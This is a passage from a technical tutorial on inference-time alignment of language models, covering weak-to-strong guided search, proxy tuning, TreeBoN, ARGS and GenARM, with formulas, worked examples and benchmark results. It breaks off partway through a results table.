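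The two small models often generate worse text than the large model they guide. They can still help because the log-ratio cancels whatever they have in common, including their mistakes. If both give a false date the same probability, its token reward is zero, and whether it appears depends on what the large model tends to write.

### Which reference model?

So far the reference model has had two roles. It is the denominator of the log-ratio, and the KL penalty keeps the tuned model close to it. Zhou and colleagues give the roles to different models. The small untuned model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ stays in the log-ratio, while the penalty now applies to departures from the large model, $\pi_{\text{base}}$. If beta is the same in both places, the ideal distribution over complete answers is

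$$p^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

In theory, a pair of small models can score complete answers from a larger model. The reward is a function of the text, whichever model wrote it, and the prompt's constant still cancels when answers to the same prompt are compared. The scores may be unreliable, though, if the small pair's training comparisons didn't include the kind of answer the larger model writes.

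Unfinished text is harder. The running total of token rewards is a soft value averaged over the continuations that $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ would write, but in the search the large model writes them. The soft value for the large model has an extra term:

$$V_{\text{base}}(y_{\le t}) = \sum_{i=1}^{t} \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})} + \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\left[\frac{\pi(\text{rest} \mid x, y_{\le t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{rest} \mid x, y_{\le t})}\right].$$

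When the large model and the small reference are the same, the extra term is zero, as in the prefix identity. Otherwise it can change which prefix is best. In the earlier example, the exponentials of the rewards for aa, ab, ba and bb were 3, 3, 5 and 0.2. With a uniform reference model, the averages after a and b were 3 and 2.6, so the small pair's running total favors a. If the large model follows b with a 90 per cent of the time, its average after b is 4.52. That makes b the better opening for the large model, but the small pair's running total still favors a.

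Zhou and colleagues use their score as an approximation, accepting that the search may not achieve the value the score assigns to a prefix. The extra term is zero for a finished answer, so the approximation affects only the choices between partial answers.

Ding, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *W2S-AlignTree*, give conditions under which the small pair ranks complete answers exactly as the large model's log-ratio would. The small tuned model's probabilities must be proportional to the large tuned model's raised to some power $\alpha$, and the same must hold for the untuned models, with the same $\alpha$. The small pair's log-ratio is then $\alpha$ times the large pair's, plus a constant. These conditions are very strong, because if they held, the small untuned model's most probable answer to any question would also be the large one's, and there would be little reason to prefer the large model's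 knowledge. A useful guide only has to raise and lower probabilities in roughly the same places as tuning the large model would.

### Chunk-level beam search

Zhou and colleagues use a variant of beam search that extends answers by several tokens at a time. Its three settings are the number of partial answers to keep ($W$), the number of continuations to sample for each ($K$) and the length of each continuation in tokens ($L$).

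1. Start with $W$ copies of the prompt.
2. Sample $K$ continuations of $L$ tokens from the large model for each partial answer, which gives $WK$ candidates.
3. Add up the small pair's token log-ratios over each candidate, from the start of the answer.
4. Keep the $W$ candidates with the highest totals and return to step 2. Finished answers stay in the competition but don't grow.
5. When all $W$ answers have ended, return the one with the highest total.

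The totals leave out beta, which doesn't affect the ranking.

Here is one round with $W = K = 2$ and $L = 5$, counting each word as a token. A user asks how to remove a wine stain, and the numbers are invented. Two partial answers remain from an earlier round: "Blot the stain with paper," with a total of 0.8, and "There are several easy ways." with a total of 0.5. The large model writes two continuations of each.

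| Partial answer | Continuation | Log-probability, small tuned model | Log-probability, small untuned model | Log-ratio | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blot the stain… | then pour on cold water | −6.1 | −6.9 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Blot the stain… | and hope for the best | −9.0 | −7.9 | −1.1 | −0.3 |
| There are several… | First blot it, don't rub | −7.2 | −8.1 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| There are several… | It depends on the fabric | −6.5 | −6.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

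The search keeps the candidates with totals of 1.6 and 1.4. The small tuned model gives "It depends on the fabric" a higher probability than "First blot it, don't rub", but so does the untuned model, so the phrase gets almost no reward. The large model's probabilities don't appear in the table; they only determine which continuations are included.

The large and small models can use different vocabularies because the program turns the large model's tokens into text and splits that text again with the small models' vocabulary. The search also works with a commercial model that returns only text, if the model can continue a partial answer.

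The search can also use an explicit reward model as the scorer instead of a log-ratio, as *From Outcomes to Processes* (2025) does.

### Between best-of-N and token-level beam search

If $W = 1$, $K = N$ and chunks have no length limit, the procedure becomes best-of-N with the small pair as the scorer. If chunks are one token long and $K$ covers the whole vocabulary, it becomes ordinary beam search on the small pair's log-ratio.

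In the token-level limit, the large model no longer affects the search, because every token is a candidate whatever probability the large model gives it, and the ranking uses only the small pair. Zhou and colleagues note that the KL penalty would then have to be added to the score explicitly, which is difficult when vocabularies differ and impossible when a provider hides its model's probabilities. Other evidence suggests that token-level search on log-ratios is fragile even when the scoring models also generate the text. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) found that scores fell rapidly as the number of beams increased, unless the method also applied a threshold based on entropy, which measures how spread out a model's next-token probabilities are.

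Sampling limits how far the search can depart from the large model. With $W = 1$, each round selects one of $K$ samples, so no continuation can become more than $K$ times as probable as it is under the large model. Best-of-16 can therefore make an answer at most 16 times as probable. When the search works in chunks, these factors multiply across rounds, so shorter chunks make the limit much looser. For a 300-token answer with $K = 4$, the limit is about a million with 30-token chunks and about $10^{36}$ with 5-token chunks. Real searches stay far below these limits. Still, $W$, $K$ and the chunk length control how far the search departs from the large model, as beta does in training, and short chunks leave more room for over-optimization.

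### GPT-2 as a guide

Zhou and colleagues first tested the method on two tasks: continuing film reviews in a positive tone and summarizing Reddit posts. They tuned GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter OpenAI model from 2019, and used the tuned and untuned versions together to guide two larger GPT-2 models as well as Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8B. They used $W = 4$, $K = 4$ and $L = 5$ throughout and compared the method with best-of-16.

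For each task, an automatic scorer rather than people labeled the comparisons that trained the small model and graded the final answers on 1,000 test prompts. On held-out data, the scorer for reviews was 93 per cent accurate and the scorer for summaries 74 per cent. The experiment therefore measures how well the pair of small models passes on the scorer's preferences, which for summaries are a rough substitute for human ones.

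On summaries, weak-to-strong search beat the other methods that don't tune the large model, and it nearly matched tuning the large models directly. Most of the large models already summarized better than the tuned GPT-2, but its guidance still improved them. On reviews, the search came second to a method that adjusts the probability of every token. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a positive tone needs only small changes of wording, such as replacing "hate" with "love", while a good summary depends on longer stretches of text.

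Their tests of the search settings fit this explanation. With 16 candidates per round, the search worked best for reviews when it kept only the top candidate and sampled 16 continuations of it. For summaries, it worked best when it kept eight candidates and sampled two continuations of each, which gives an unpromising start more time to recover. Shorter chunks improved results for reviews, while chunks of intermediate length worked best for summaries.

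### AlpacaEval 2.0

The harder test was AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 varied instructions. GPT-4-turbo judges whether a model's answer beats its own, and a statistical correction reduces its bias towards long answers. Zhou and colleagues used two pairs of openly available 7-billion-parameter models, Zephyr and Tulu, as guides. In each pair, the untuned model had only supervised fine-tuning, while the tuned one also had DPO. On their own, the tuned guides won 13.2 and 9.5 per cent of comparisons. The table gives length-controlled win rates in per cent.

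| Large model | Unguided | Best-of-N, Zephyr | Search, Zephyr | Best-of-N, Tulu | Search, Tulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 10.1 | 13.1 | 13.7 | 11.6 | 13.2 |
| Llama-2-70b-chat | 16.2 | 17.6 | 19.1 | 16.7 | 19.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.9 | 25.4 | 27.2 | 22.4 | 26.0 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 34.4 | 36.6 | 37.9 | 36.0 | 39.1 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 16.0 | 19.6 | 20.1 | 18.6 | 19.8 |

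In the paper's best-known results, search guided by Zephyr raised Llama-3-70B-Instruct from 34.4 to 37.9 per cent and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct from 16.0 to 20.1 per cent. Best-of-N with the same number of candidates, where Zephyr chose among four finished answers, achieved 2.2 of the 3.5 points gained for the Llama model and 3.6 of the 4.1 points gained for the OpenAI model. The search for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct used chunks of 100 tokens to avoid sending the text back too often, so it had few chances to intervene and resembled best-of-N.

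With 805 prompts, a win rate near 35 per cent has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so most of the gaps between search and best-of-N are too small to establish individually. But search beat best-of-N in all ten combinations of guide and large model. The combinations share prompts and models, so they aren't ten independent trials, but the pattern is unlikely to be luck. The judge is a bigger concern, because both guides had trained on answers that GPT-4 rated, and a closely related model graded the results. Some of the gain may therefore reflect biases particular to GPT-4.

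Zhou and colleagues also tried the beam search of Rafailov and colleagues, in which a model searches for text to which it assigns high probability itself. With 16 beams, Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 22.9 to 21.9 per cent, and with four beams, Llama-3-70B-Instruct rose only from 34.4 to 34.9 per cent. On these models, the improvement seems to have needed guidance from the small pair as well as a search.

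### Reweighting tokens instead of searching

An older way to use a small pair is to change the large model's token probabilities directly. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, call this emulated fine-tuning. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, call it proxy tuning. Both draw each token from

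$$\tilde p(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{Z(s)}\, \pi_{\text{base}}(a \mid s)\, \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)},$$

where $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Liu and colleagues write it as adding the difference between the small models' logits to the large model's logits, which gives the same probabilities.

Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the idea with a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. With invented numbers:

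| Next token | Large untuned | Small untuned | Small tuned | Small pair's ratio | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Paris | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 1.75 | 0.74 |
| Beijing | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 2.00 | 0.21 |

After tuning, the small model tends to answer with a place, as the question requires, but it favors the wrong city. The large model favors the right city over others but is likely to give the year instead. Together, the two models usually answer Paris.

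Calculating the product requires the large model's token probabilities and a vocabulary that all three models share. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) removes the need for a shared vocabulary by converting each model's predictions into predictions of the next byte. A version of Llama 3.1 steered this way consistently outperformed both the untuned Llama and the small tuned model.

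The formula also only approximates the ideal distribution $p^*$. Computing $p^*$ exactly would require normalizing over every possible complete answer, so Mitchell and colleagues normalize one token at a time instead. This leaves out the same extra term as the search does. In the a-and-b example, suppose the large model starts with either letter equally often. The ideal distribution opens with b 60 per cent of the time, because the large model usually produces the excellent ending, while reweighting opens with b 46 per cent of the time.

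Even so, the approximation can work well. Liu and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model and its untuned version to steer the untuned 70-billion-parameter model. They report that this closed 88 per cent of the gap to the 70-billion-parameter chat model, averaged over five measures. The results varied widely between measures. On arithmetic word problems, accuracy rose from 9.6 to 32.0 per cent, about half of the way to the chat model's 51.8. On TruthfulQA, a set of misleading questions, the steered model gave truthful and informative answers 85.1 per cent of the time, compared with 79.6 for the chat model. Steering worked less well for code. In three of four tests, the small code model did better alone than when combined with the larger model, so the larger model's general pretraining added nothing useful in those tests.

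Across three model families, Mitchell and colleagues found that combining a large untuned model with a small pair, one tuned and one untuned, captured nearly 70 per cent of the large tuned model's improvement in factual accuracy over the small tuned one, but less of its improvement in helpfulness. GPT-4 graded the answers. It agreed with human annotators on whether an answer contained an error only 61 per cent of the time, although a careful check of 30 disagreements found that GPT-4 was usually right.

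### Why does the choice of method matter?

Unlike search, reweighting can produce text that the large model would almost never generate on its own. Suppose the large model gives a token a probability of 0.0001 and the small pair's ratio for it is 1,000. Reweighting raises the probability to about 9 per cent, while a search with four samples has at most a 0.04 per cent chance of sampling the token. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on arithmetic solutions that mark the final answer with four hash signs. When they used it to steer a large model that had not been trained on that format, more than 99 per cent of the steered model's solutions used the format.

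The same power can also introduce errors, because ratios between very small probabilities are unreliable. Mitchell and colleagues tried ignoring the larger model's correction for tokens that the small tuned model considered unlikely. The mildest version of this filter reduced factual errors from 0.300 to 0.289 per prompt, but two stricter versions increased them to about 0.35. Unreliable ratios may have caused few errors in their tests, or the filter may have been a poor remedy.

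A large model that already follows instructions has less need for improbable tokens. Llama-2-70b-chat had a win rate of 16.2 per cent on its own. When Zhou and colleagues applied emulated fine-tuning to it, using the best of four guidance strengths, the rate was 15.5 per cent with Zephyr and 16.6 per cent with Tulu. Search reached about 19 per cent with either. Later work on reasoning found that a fairly wide range of strengths works well. *ProxyThinker* (2025) steered a 32-billion-parameter vision-language model with 7-billion-parameter reasoning models, and multiplying the logit difference by anything from 0.1 to 1.0 produced noticeable gains. As the multiplier approached 1.5, performance moved closer to that of the small model. *RAST* (2025) reports good results for multipliers between 0.3 and 1.5.

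Reweighting also preserves more variety than search, because it draws a single answer from a changed distribution instead of picking the highest-scoring candidate. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) argues for sampling even when a separate reward model is available. In its tests with general-purpose reward models, best-of-N was not effective, while its sampling method continued to improve.

### What have later tests found?

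Ding and colleagues retested chunk-level beam search in 2025 on instructions from a different dataset, with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and its pretrained version as the guides. The test also addressed whether the untuned guide can be a plain pretrained model instead of a supervised fine-tuned one, which Zhou and colleagues had left open. Two reward models graded answers from eight large models. Guidance raised the average score in 11 of the 16 comparisons and lowered it in five. One reward model's score rose from −3.45 to −1.44 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct but fell from −6.48 to −8.04 for Tulu-2-7b.

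Guidance helped more often when the large model had already been through preference training (seven of eight comparisons) than when it had not (four of eight). This makes sense because the search can only choose among the large model's own proposals. However, Ding and colleagues ran the search as a baseline for their own method, so they had less reason to find its best settings.

Their method replaces beam search with a tree search that can return to prefixes it passed over. It scores each prefix by the best continuation found so far, and it explores more widely where the large model's next-token probabilities are spread out. The tree search beat the unguided model in all 16 comparisons, although chunk-level beam search did better on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Scoring prefixes by the average of their continuations rather than the best lowered its score on Llama-3-8B summaries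 from 2.18 to 1.46. This agrees with the earlier worst-case examples, in which an average hid the one excellent ending.

*Well Begun is Half Done* (2025) addresses poor proposals more directly by having a small tuned model write the opening of the answer and the large untuned model continue it. Other methods apply guidance only at certain tokens. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) found that a small value model could steer a much larger language model well, often intervening at even fewer tokens than when the two were similar in size. *Trust Your Guide Only When Certain* (2026) uses uncertainty to decide when to apply guidance.

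*ALIGNBEAM* (2026) mixes a guide's token predictions into a larger model's across different vocabularies, and another language model judges the candidate beams. To help separate the guide's contribution from that of the search, a control replaced the tuned guide for Llama-3.1-8B with an untuned model. About half of the increase in refusals of harmful requests remained, so much of the benefit in this system came from generating and judging several candidates. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 80.2 per cent on a safety benchmark with a half-billion-parameter guide and 98.2 per cent with a 7-billion-parameter guide. *ALIGNBEAM* attributes the gap to calibration, meaning how well a model's probabilities match reality, rather than to size itself.

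Developers who can train the large model can use the small pair to generate its training data. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) generates text by contrasting small models' predictions, then trains the larger model on that text. Training on text generated with 3-billion-parameter models substantially improved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which could then answer without guidance from the small models.

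## How do token rewards reduce the cost of search?

Token rewards can reduce the computation needed for search in three ways. They remove the need to train a value network, because their running total scores unfinished text. They let a program drop weak candidates before generating the rest of their text. They score every possible next token at once, whereas an explicit reward model would have to run once for each candidate.

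Search with token rewards requires running the tuned and reference models alongside the model that generates the text. These scoring passes are repeated for every answer, whereas training a value network happens only once.

### A worked count

Best-of-16 sampling with 128-token answers generates 2,048 tokens. A program could instead generate the first 32 tokens of each answer, keep the four openings with the highest total token reward so far, and finish only those. This would take 512 tokens for the openings and 384 for the rest, or 896 in all, which is 56 per cent fewer.

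The compute saving changes when scoring is included. The table counts each token that passes through a model and assumes all the models are the same size.

| Procedure | Tokens written | Tokens scored | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16, explicit reward model chooses | 2,048 | 2,048 | 4,096 |
| Pruned to four, separate tuned and reference models | 896 | 1,792 | 2,688 |
| Pruned to four, the writing model is also the reference model | 896 | 896 | 1,792 |
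| Pruned to four by a separate pair, explicit reward model makes the final choice | 896 | 1,536 | 2,432 |

Using a separate pair of scoring models reduces the compute saving from 56 to 34 per cent. The saving returns to 56 per cent if the writing model is also the reference model, because writing a token already produces its reference probability. Scoring also takes less compute when the scoring models are small. When a pair of 124-million-parameter models guides an 8-billion-parameter model, scoring 1,792 tokens takes about as much compute as writing 28.

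Token counts are a poor guide to latency. If the hardware can generate all sixteen drafts in parallel, best-of-16 takes 128 consecutive steps. The pruned search also takes 128 steps, plus a pause for scoring. The pause is short because a model can process existing text all at once but has to write new text one token at a time. So on such hardware, pruning mainly frees capacity for other work. *Accelerating Large Language Model Reasoning via Speculative Search* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes latency as severely limiting the use of tree search for reasoning.

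Memory is another cost that token counts leave out. Three 7-billion-parameter models, stored at two bytes per parameter, take up about 42 gigabytes.

### When does early pruning lose the best answer?

Pruning works only if the score of an opening predicts the score of the finished answer. If a search cuts sixteen openings to the four with the highest scores, and those scores are unrelated to the final ones, the opening that would have led to the best answer survives only a quarter of the time. If the opening and final scores follow normal distributions with a correlation of 0.5, it survives about 60 per cent of the time. After two lines, no score can separate a correct solution from one that will go wrong in its tenth line, because the flawed one looks no worse so far. As the worst-case examples showed, even exact soft values can rank the best answer's opening too low.

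Explicit reward models can also score partial answers unreliably, because they usually learn from complete ones. In *TreeBoN*, Qiu, Lu and colleagues (2024) tracked one model's score sentence by sentence through an explanation of variance. The score fell by 6.1 at the sentence introducing a formula and rose by 4.1 when the explanation of the symbols began. In another test, the score for the first third of an answer barely correlated with the score for the whole answer. However, that test used answers to a single prompt, and Qiu and colleagues don't report the same comparison for implicit rewards.

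### How TreeBoN works

TreeBoN combines best-of-N with early pruning by implicit rewards. With its usual settings of 128 candidates, four layers and four branches, and a limit of 384 tokens, it works as follows:

1. The base model writes 128 openings of 96 tokens each.
2. A DPO-tuned model scores the openings with a weighted sum of token log-ratios, and the program keeps the best 32.
3. The base model writes four different 96-token continuations of each, which brings the number of candidates back to 128.
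4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 twice more, until the answers are complete.
5. An explicit reward model scores the 128 complete answers and the program returns the best.

This is close to chunk-level beam search, except that an explicit reward model makes the final choice.

TreeBoN refills the pool after every cut, so it generates 128 × 384 = 49,152 tokens, as many as best-of-128. It saves no tokens at a given N, but it uses them to continue better openings. It needs fewer tokens only if a smaller N gives answers that are just as good.

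Qiu and colleagues generated text with a fine-tuned version of Llama 3 8B. Their main guide was a DPO model trained from it, so the fine-tuned model also supplied the reference probabilities. Because the DPO model was trained on preferences generated by the explicit reward model that makes the final choice, the pruning and the final choice were more likely to agree than with unrelated models.

### Which partial reward works best?

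Qiu and colleagues tried six ways of scoring an unfinished answer. Here $\rho_k$ is the log-ratio of the $k$-th token and $K$ is the number of tokens so far. GPT-4 compared the answers from each method with those from best-of-128 on 100 instructions from the AlpacaFarm dataset, and the win rates are averages over three runs with a limit of 384 tokens.

| Partial reward | Formula | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
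| Plain | $\sum \rho_k$ | 61.5 |
| Weighted by position | $\sum \rho_k / k$ | 62.1 |
| Exponentially decayed | $\sum 0.95^k \rho_k$ | 57.0 |
| Length-normalized | $\frac{1}{K}\sum \rho_k$ | 59.1 |
| Tuned model's log-probability | $\sum \log \pi(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})$ | 21.7 |
| Log-probability, length-normalized | $\frac{1}{K}\sum \log \pi(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})$ | 22.0 |

TreeBoN uses the position-weighted version, which gives the first ten tokens of a 96-token opening 57 per cent of the weight. Qiu and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that the first few tokens can indicate whether an answer will be safe. But each win rate has a standard error of almost 3 points, so the experiment doesn't establish that the weighting beats the plain sum. The plain and length-normalized sums should give nearly the same search, because candidates in the same layer have the same length unless they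 have already ended, and dividing their scores by the same number doesn't change their order.

A weakness of exponential decay is that tokens after the 96th carry less than 1 per cent of the total weight, so the opening almost entirely determines how later candidates rank. The search will therefore tend to keep all four continuations of the eight best openings after the second cut, and only descendants of the best two openings after the third.

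Pruning by log-ratios worked much better than pruning by the tuned model's log-probability. Pruning by log-probability was far worse than not pruning, even though the same explicit reward model made the final choice. Ranking the base model's drafts by log-probability likely favored the most predictable openings, as in likelihood search.

### What does the tree gain for the same number of tokens?

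Qiu and colleagues also tested TreeBoN on UltraFeedback, HH-RLHF (dialogues rated for helpfulness and harmlessness) and TutorEval (science questions), and tried a second DPO guide from Salesforce. At 192 tokens, TreeBoN with either guide won 61–65 per cent of comparisons with best-of-128 on every dataset. At 768 tokens, the win rate averaged over the four datasets had fallen from 63 to 57 per cent with the Salesforce guide, and from 62 to 50 per cent, which is no advantage, with the main guide.

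To see where the gain comes from, Qiu and colleagues removed parts of the method. These are win rates against best-of-128 on AlpacaFarm with the main guide, at four length limits:

| Method | 192 | 384 | 576 | 768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, explicit reward model prunes | 50.5 | 51.7 | 51.3 | 53.0 |
| No tree, plain implicit reward chooses the final answer | 64.9 | 51.3 | 43.1 | 39.3 |
| No tree, weighted implicit reward chooses the final answer | 58.5 | 52.2 | 57.5 | 53.2 |
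| TreeBoN | 63.6 | 62.2 | 58.2 | 51.3 |

A tree pruned by the explicit reward model barely improved on best-of-128, which supports the claim that such models score partial text badly. At 192 tokens, choosing among finished answers by implicit reward, without a tree, worked as well as TreeBoN. The tree clearly improved results only at 384 tokens. The plain implicit reward also became unreliable for judging long answers, so a search guided only by this reward would need another way to choose the final answer.

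On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, TreeBoN solved 73 per cent with a limit of 576 tokens, compared with 64 per cent for best-of-128. With a limit of 768 tokens, the rates were 67 and 65 per cent respectively. Each rate is based on 100 problems, so its standard error is nearly 5 points.

### Can a smaller search match a larger one?

TreeBoN can reportedly match best-of-128 with only eight candidates, or 6.3 per cent of the computation. At 384 tokens, it won 54.5 per cent of comparisons against best-of-128, with a standard error of 2.9 points. This is good evidence that it was not much worse, but weak evidence that it was better.

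The same data suggest that best-of-128 was an easy baseline to match. TreeBoN with eight candidates won 56.4 per cent of comparisons with best-of-8, and almost the same share against best-of-128. Sampling 128 answers instead of eight may therefore have improved best-of-N only slightly, as judged by GPT-4. A direct comparison of best-of-8 with best-of-128 would show how much of the compute saving was possible without a tree.

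The 6.3 per cent figure also leaves out some of the scoring. Qiu and colleagues count one writing model and one scoring model for each method, but TreeBoN runs a DPO model during the search and an explicit reward model at the end. At the same N, TreeBoN uses about 10–40 per cent more total computation than best-of-N, depending on how much computation the reward model can reuse from openings that several answers share. The true figure for eight candidates is therefore around 7–9 per cent, which is still a large saving. Qiu and colleagues don't report how long either method took.

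They also compared TreeBoN with two methods that use an explicit reward model on partial text. Speculative rejection drops low-scoring drafts partway through, and CARDS accepts or rejects short segments as the model writes them. Each method could write about 3,000 tokens per prompt for 192-token answers, or 6,000 for 384-token answers. Against best-of-16, TreeBoN won 63 per cent of comparisons at the shorter length and 55 per cent at the longer, while the other methods won between 49 and 51 per cent. The comparison controls for the number of tokens written but not the number of scoring passes.

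Another test compared TreeBoN, using 64 candidates, with a beam search of width 128 that ranked text by the Salesforce model's own probabilities. TreeBoN won 55 per cent of comparisons at 192 tokens and 58 per cent at 384.

### Guiding every token with a whole-answer reward model

TreeBoN intervenes once every few dozen tokens. Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, intervene at every token, using an ordinary explicit reward model. Their program takes the $k$ tokens that the base model considers most likely, usually ten, and gives each candidate $v$ the score

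$$\text{score}(v) = \text{LM}(v \mid s) + w\, r(s, v),$$

where LM is the base model's output for the token, $r$ is the reward model's score for the text with that token added, and $w$ sets the strength of the guidance. In the greedy version, the program writes the candidate with the highest score. A 128-token answer with $k = 10$ therefore takes 1,280 reward-model evaluations.

On HH-RLHF, this raised the average reward by 19.56 per cent over greedy generation, and GPT-4 preferred ARGS or called a tie in 64.33 per cent of comparisons. The percentage increase is hard to interpret because adding a constant to every reward would change it without changing any preference. The fall in average reward when $w$ became too large is more informative. The same reward model guided and graded the text, so its scores for partial text were misleading even as predictions of its own score for the finished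 text.

ARGS remains a common baseline. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) uses it with 25 candidates per token.

### Reward models built for single tokens

Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, train a reward model that scores tokens directly. They call it an autoregressive reward model because, like a language model, it assigns probabilities to the next token given the text so far. The reward for an answer is simply its log-probability under this model, $\pi_r$. The training loss is

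$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta_r \log \pi_r(y_w \mid x) - \beta_r \log \pi_r(y_l \mid x)\big)\big],$$

which is the DPO loss without the reference model. To write an answer, the program draws each token from

$$\tilde p(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(a \mid s)\, \pi_r(a \mid s)^{1/\beta}.$$

This is the reweighting rule of emulated fine-tuning, with $\pi_r$ in place of the small pair's ratio. Each token requires one pass through the base model and one through the reward model. Xu and colleagues still have to train a reward model, but this took only 4 per cent longer than training a conventional one of the same size, and they don't have to train a value network afterwards.

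Removing the reference model saves a scoring pass, but it also changes what the token rewards mean. A log-probability reflects how common a token is as well as how good it is, so the decoding rule counts commonness twice. In the main experiment, the reward model started as a copy of the base model and $\beta$ was 1 during generation, so before any preference training the rule would square the base model's probabilities. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 would become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 after normalization. This is the same as sampling at a lower temperature, which can improve text without any learned preferences. The published comparisons don't include a control that guides the base model with an untrained copy of itself, which would show how much of the gain comes from this effect.

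Without a reference model, the reward also favors short answers at the start of training. Suppose two equally good answers have 10 and 100 tokens, each with an average log-probability of −0.5 per token. With $\beta_r = 0.05$, as in the main experiment, the untrained reward model predicts that people will prefer the shorter one 90 per cent of the time. Training has to correct this bias, which DPO avoids because its implicit rewards all start at zero.

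### What does GenARM's theorem claim?

Xu and colleagues prove for plain log-probabilities what Rafailov and colleagues had proved for log-ratios: they can express the same preferences as any conventional reward model. From any reward $r(x,y)$, they subtract $\log \sum_z e^{r(x,z)}$. The exponentials of the new rewards then sum to one over all answers, so they form a probability distribution, which can serve as $\pi_r$. For each set of equivalent rewards there is exactly one such distribution. (The sum has to be finite, which a length limit guarantees.)

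GenARM concludes from this that an autoregressive reward model can guide a base model towards any distribution that a conventional reward model could. This holds for the ideal distribution over complete answers, but the method normalizes its probabilities one token at a time, as emulated fine-tuning does, which generally produces a different distribution. The theorem also does not establish whether training on real comparisons will find the right $\pi_r$.

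### Speed and quality

Xu and colleagues timed four methods on a single GPU, each with a 7-billion-parameter base model and a reward model of the same size. GPT-4 then compared answers to 300 prompts from HH-RLHF. Transfer-Q, the slowest method, tries ten candidates for each token, extends each by 20 tokens and scores the results.

| Compared with GenARM | Seconds per 128 tokens | GenARM wins (%) | Ties (%) | GenARM loses (%) |
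|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 7.7 | 65 | 8 | 26 |
| CARDS | 87.1 | 55 | 5 | 40 |
| Transfer-Q | 130.5 | 66 | 6 | 28 |
| DPO-tuned model | not reported | 48 | 7 | 45 |

GenARM took 7.3 seconds, 12 times as fast as CARDS and 18 times as fast as Transfer-Q, which can generate up to 25,600 extra tokens for a 128-token answer. But it was only 6 per cent faster than ARGS, even though ARGS evaluates ten candidates for every token. A GPU can evaluate ten short candidates together in little more time than one, so the delay grows much less than the number of evaluations. GenARM's advantage over ARGS is that its answers are better.

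With 300 prompts, GenARM's small lead over DPO could easily be chance. A DPO-tuned model also needs one pass per token, which is roughly half of GenARM's computation when GenARM's base and reward models are the same size. GenARM makes more sense when the base model is too large to train. Adding a 7-billion-parameter reward model to a 70-billion-parameter base model increases computation per token by only about 10 per cent.

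Xu and colleagues tested that case with the Tulu 2 models on AlpacaEval 2. When answers were compared with those of the 7-billion-parameter base model, GenARM recovered more than 70 per cent of the gap between the large base model and its DPO-tuned version. It also beat best-of-16 at every size, with about a sixteenth of the computation. When answers were compared with GPT-4's, however, best-of-16 had a higher length-controlled win rate than both GenARM and the 70-billion-parameter DPO model. Xu and colleagues attribute this to best-of-16's shorter answers, and GenARM still won when they compared the two methods directly.

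ARGS did badly on these longer answers. It produced gibberish at its original strength of $w = 1.5$, so Xu and colleagues had to reduce $w$ to 0.4.

GenARM can also balance several goals, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, by multiplying in a separate reward model for each. Users can change the balance without retraining, but every extra goal adds another reward model pass per token. *PARM* (2025) avoids the extra passes by blending parameters within one reward model according to the user's priorities. *UniARM* (2026) also uses a single reward model for several goals.

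### Training a second model to stand in for the search

Monte Carlo tree search in the style of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, repeatedly explores possible continuations and favors those that a value network rates highly. In *Language Models as Implicit Tree Search*, Chen, Lai and colleagues (2025) train a second language model, without a value network, to imitate the choices such a search would make.

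They start from a 2020 result by Jean-Bastien Grill and colleagues. As the number of simulations grows, the share of visits that the search gives each option approaches

$$\pi_{\text{search}}(a \mid s) = \frac{\lambda\, \pi(a \mid s)}{\alpha(s) - Q(s,a)}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the tuned model, $Q$ is the option's estimated value, $\lambda$ depends on the number of simulations, and $\alpha(s)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Finding $\alpha(s)$ takes a separate numerical search at every prefix, which is impractical for text. Chen and colleagues instead solve for the value, much as DPO solves for the reward:

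$$Q(s,a) = \alpha(s) - \lambda\, \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{search}}(a \mid s)}.$$

The unknown $\alpha(s)$ cancels when we compare options at the same prefix. Suppose the tuned model gives each of two options a probability of 0.2, while the second model gives them 0.4 and 0.1. With $\lambda = 1$, the first option is worth 1.5 more. Chen and colleagues can therefore train the second model on preference pairs. They then alternate between the two models. The second model generates new answers, the tuned model ranks them, and the best pairs become further training data.

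For mathematics, each option is a sentence rather than a token. The table compares the method (ITS) with searches that use a trained value network, in experiments that start from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. In the Game of 24, the model has to combine four numbers to make 24.

| Method | GSM8K accuracy (%) | Tokens | Game of 24 accuracy (%) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
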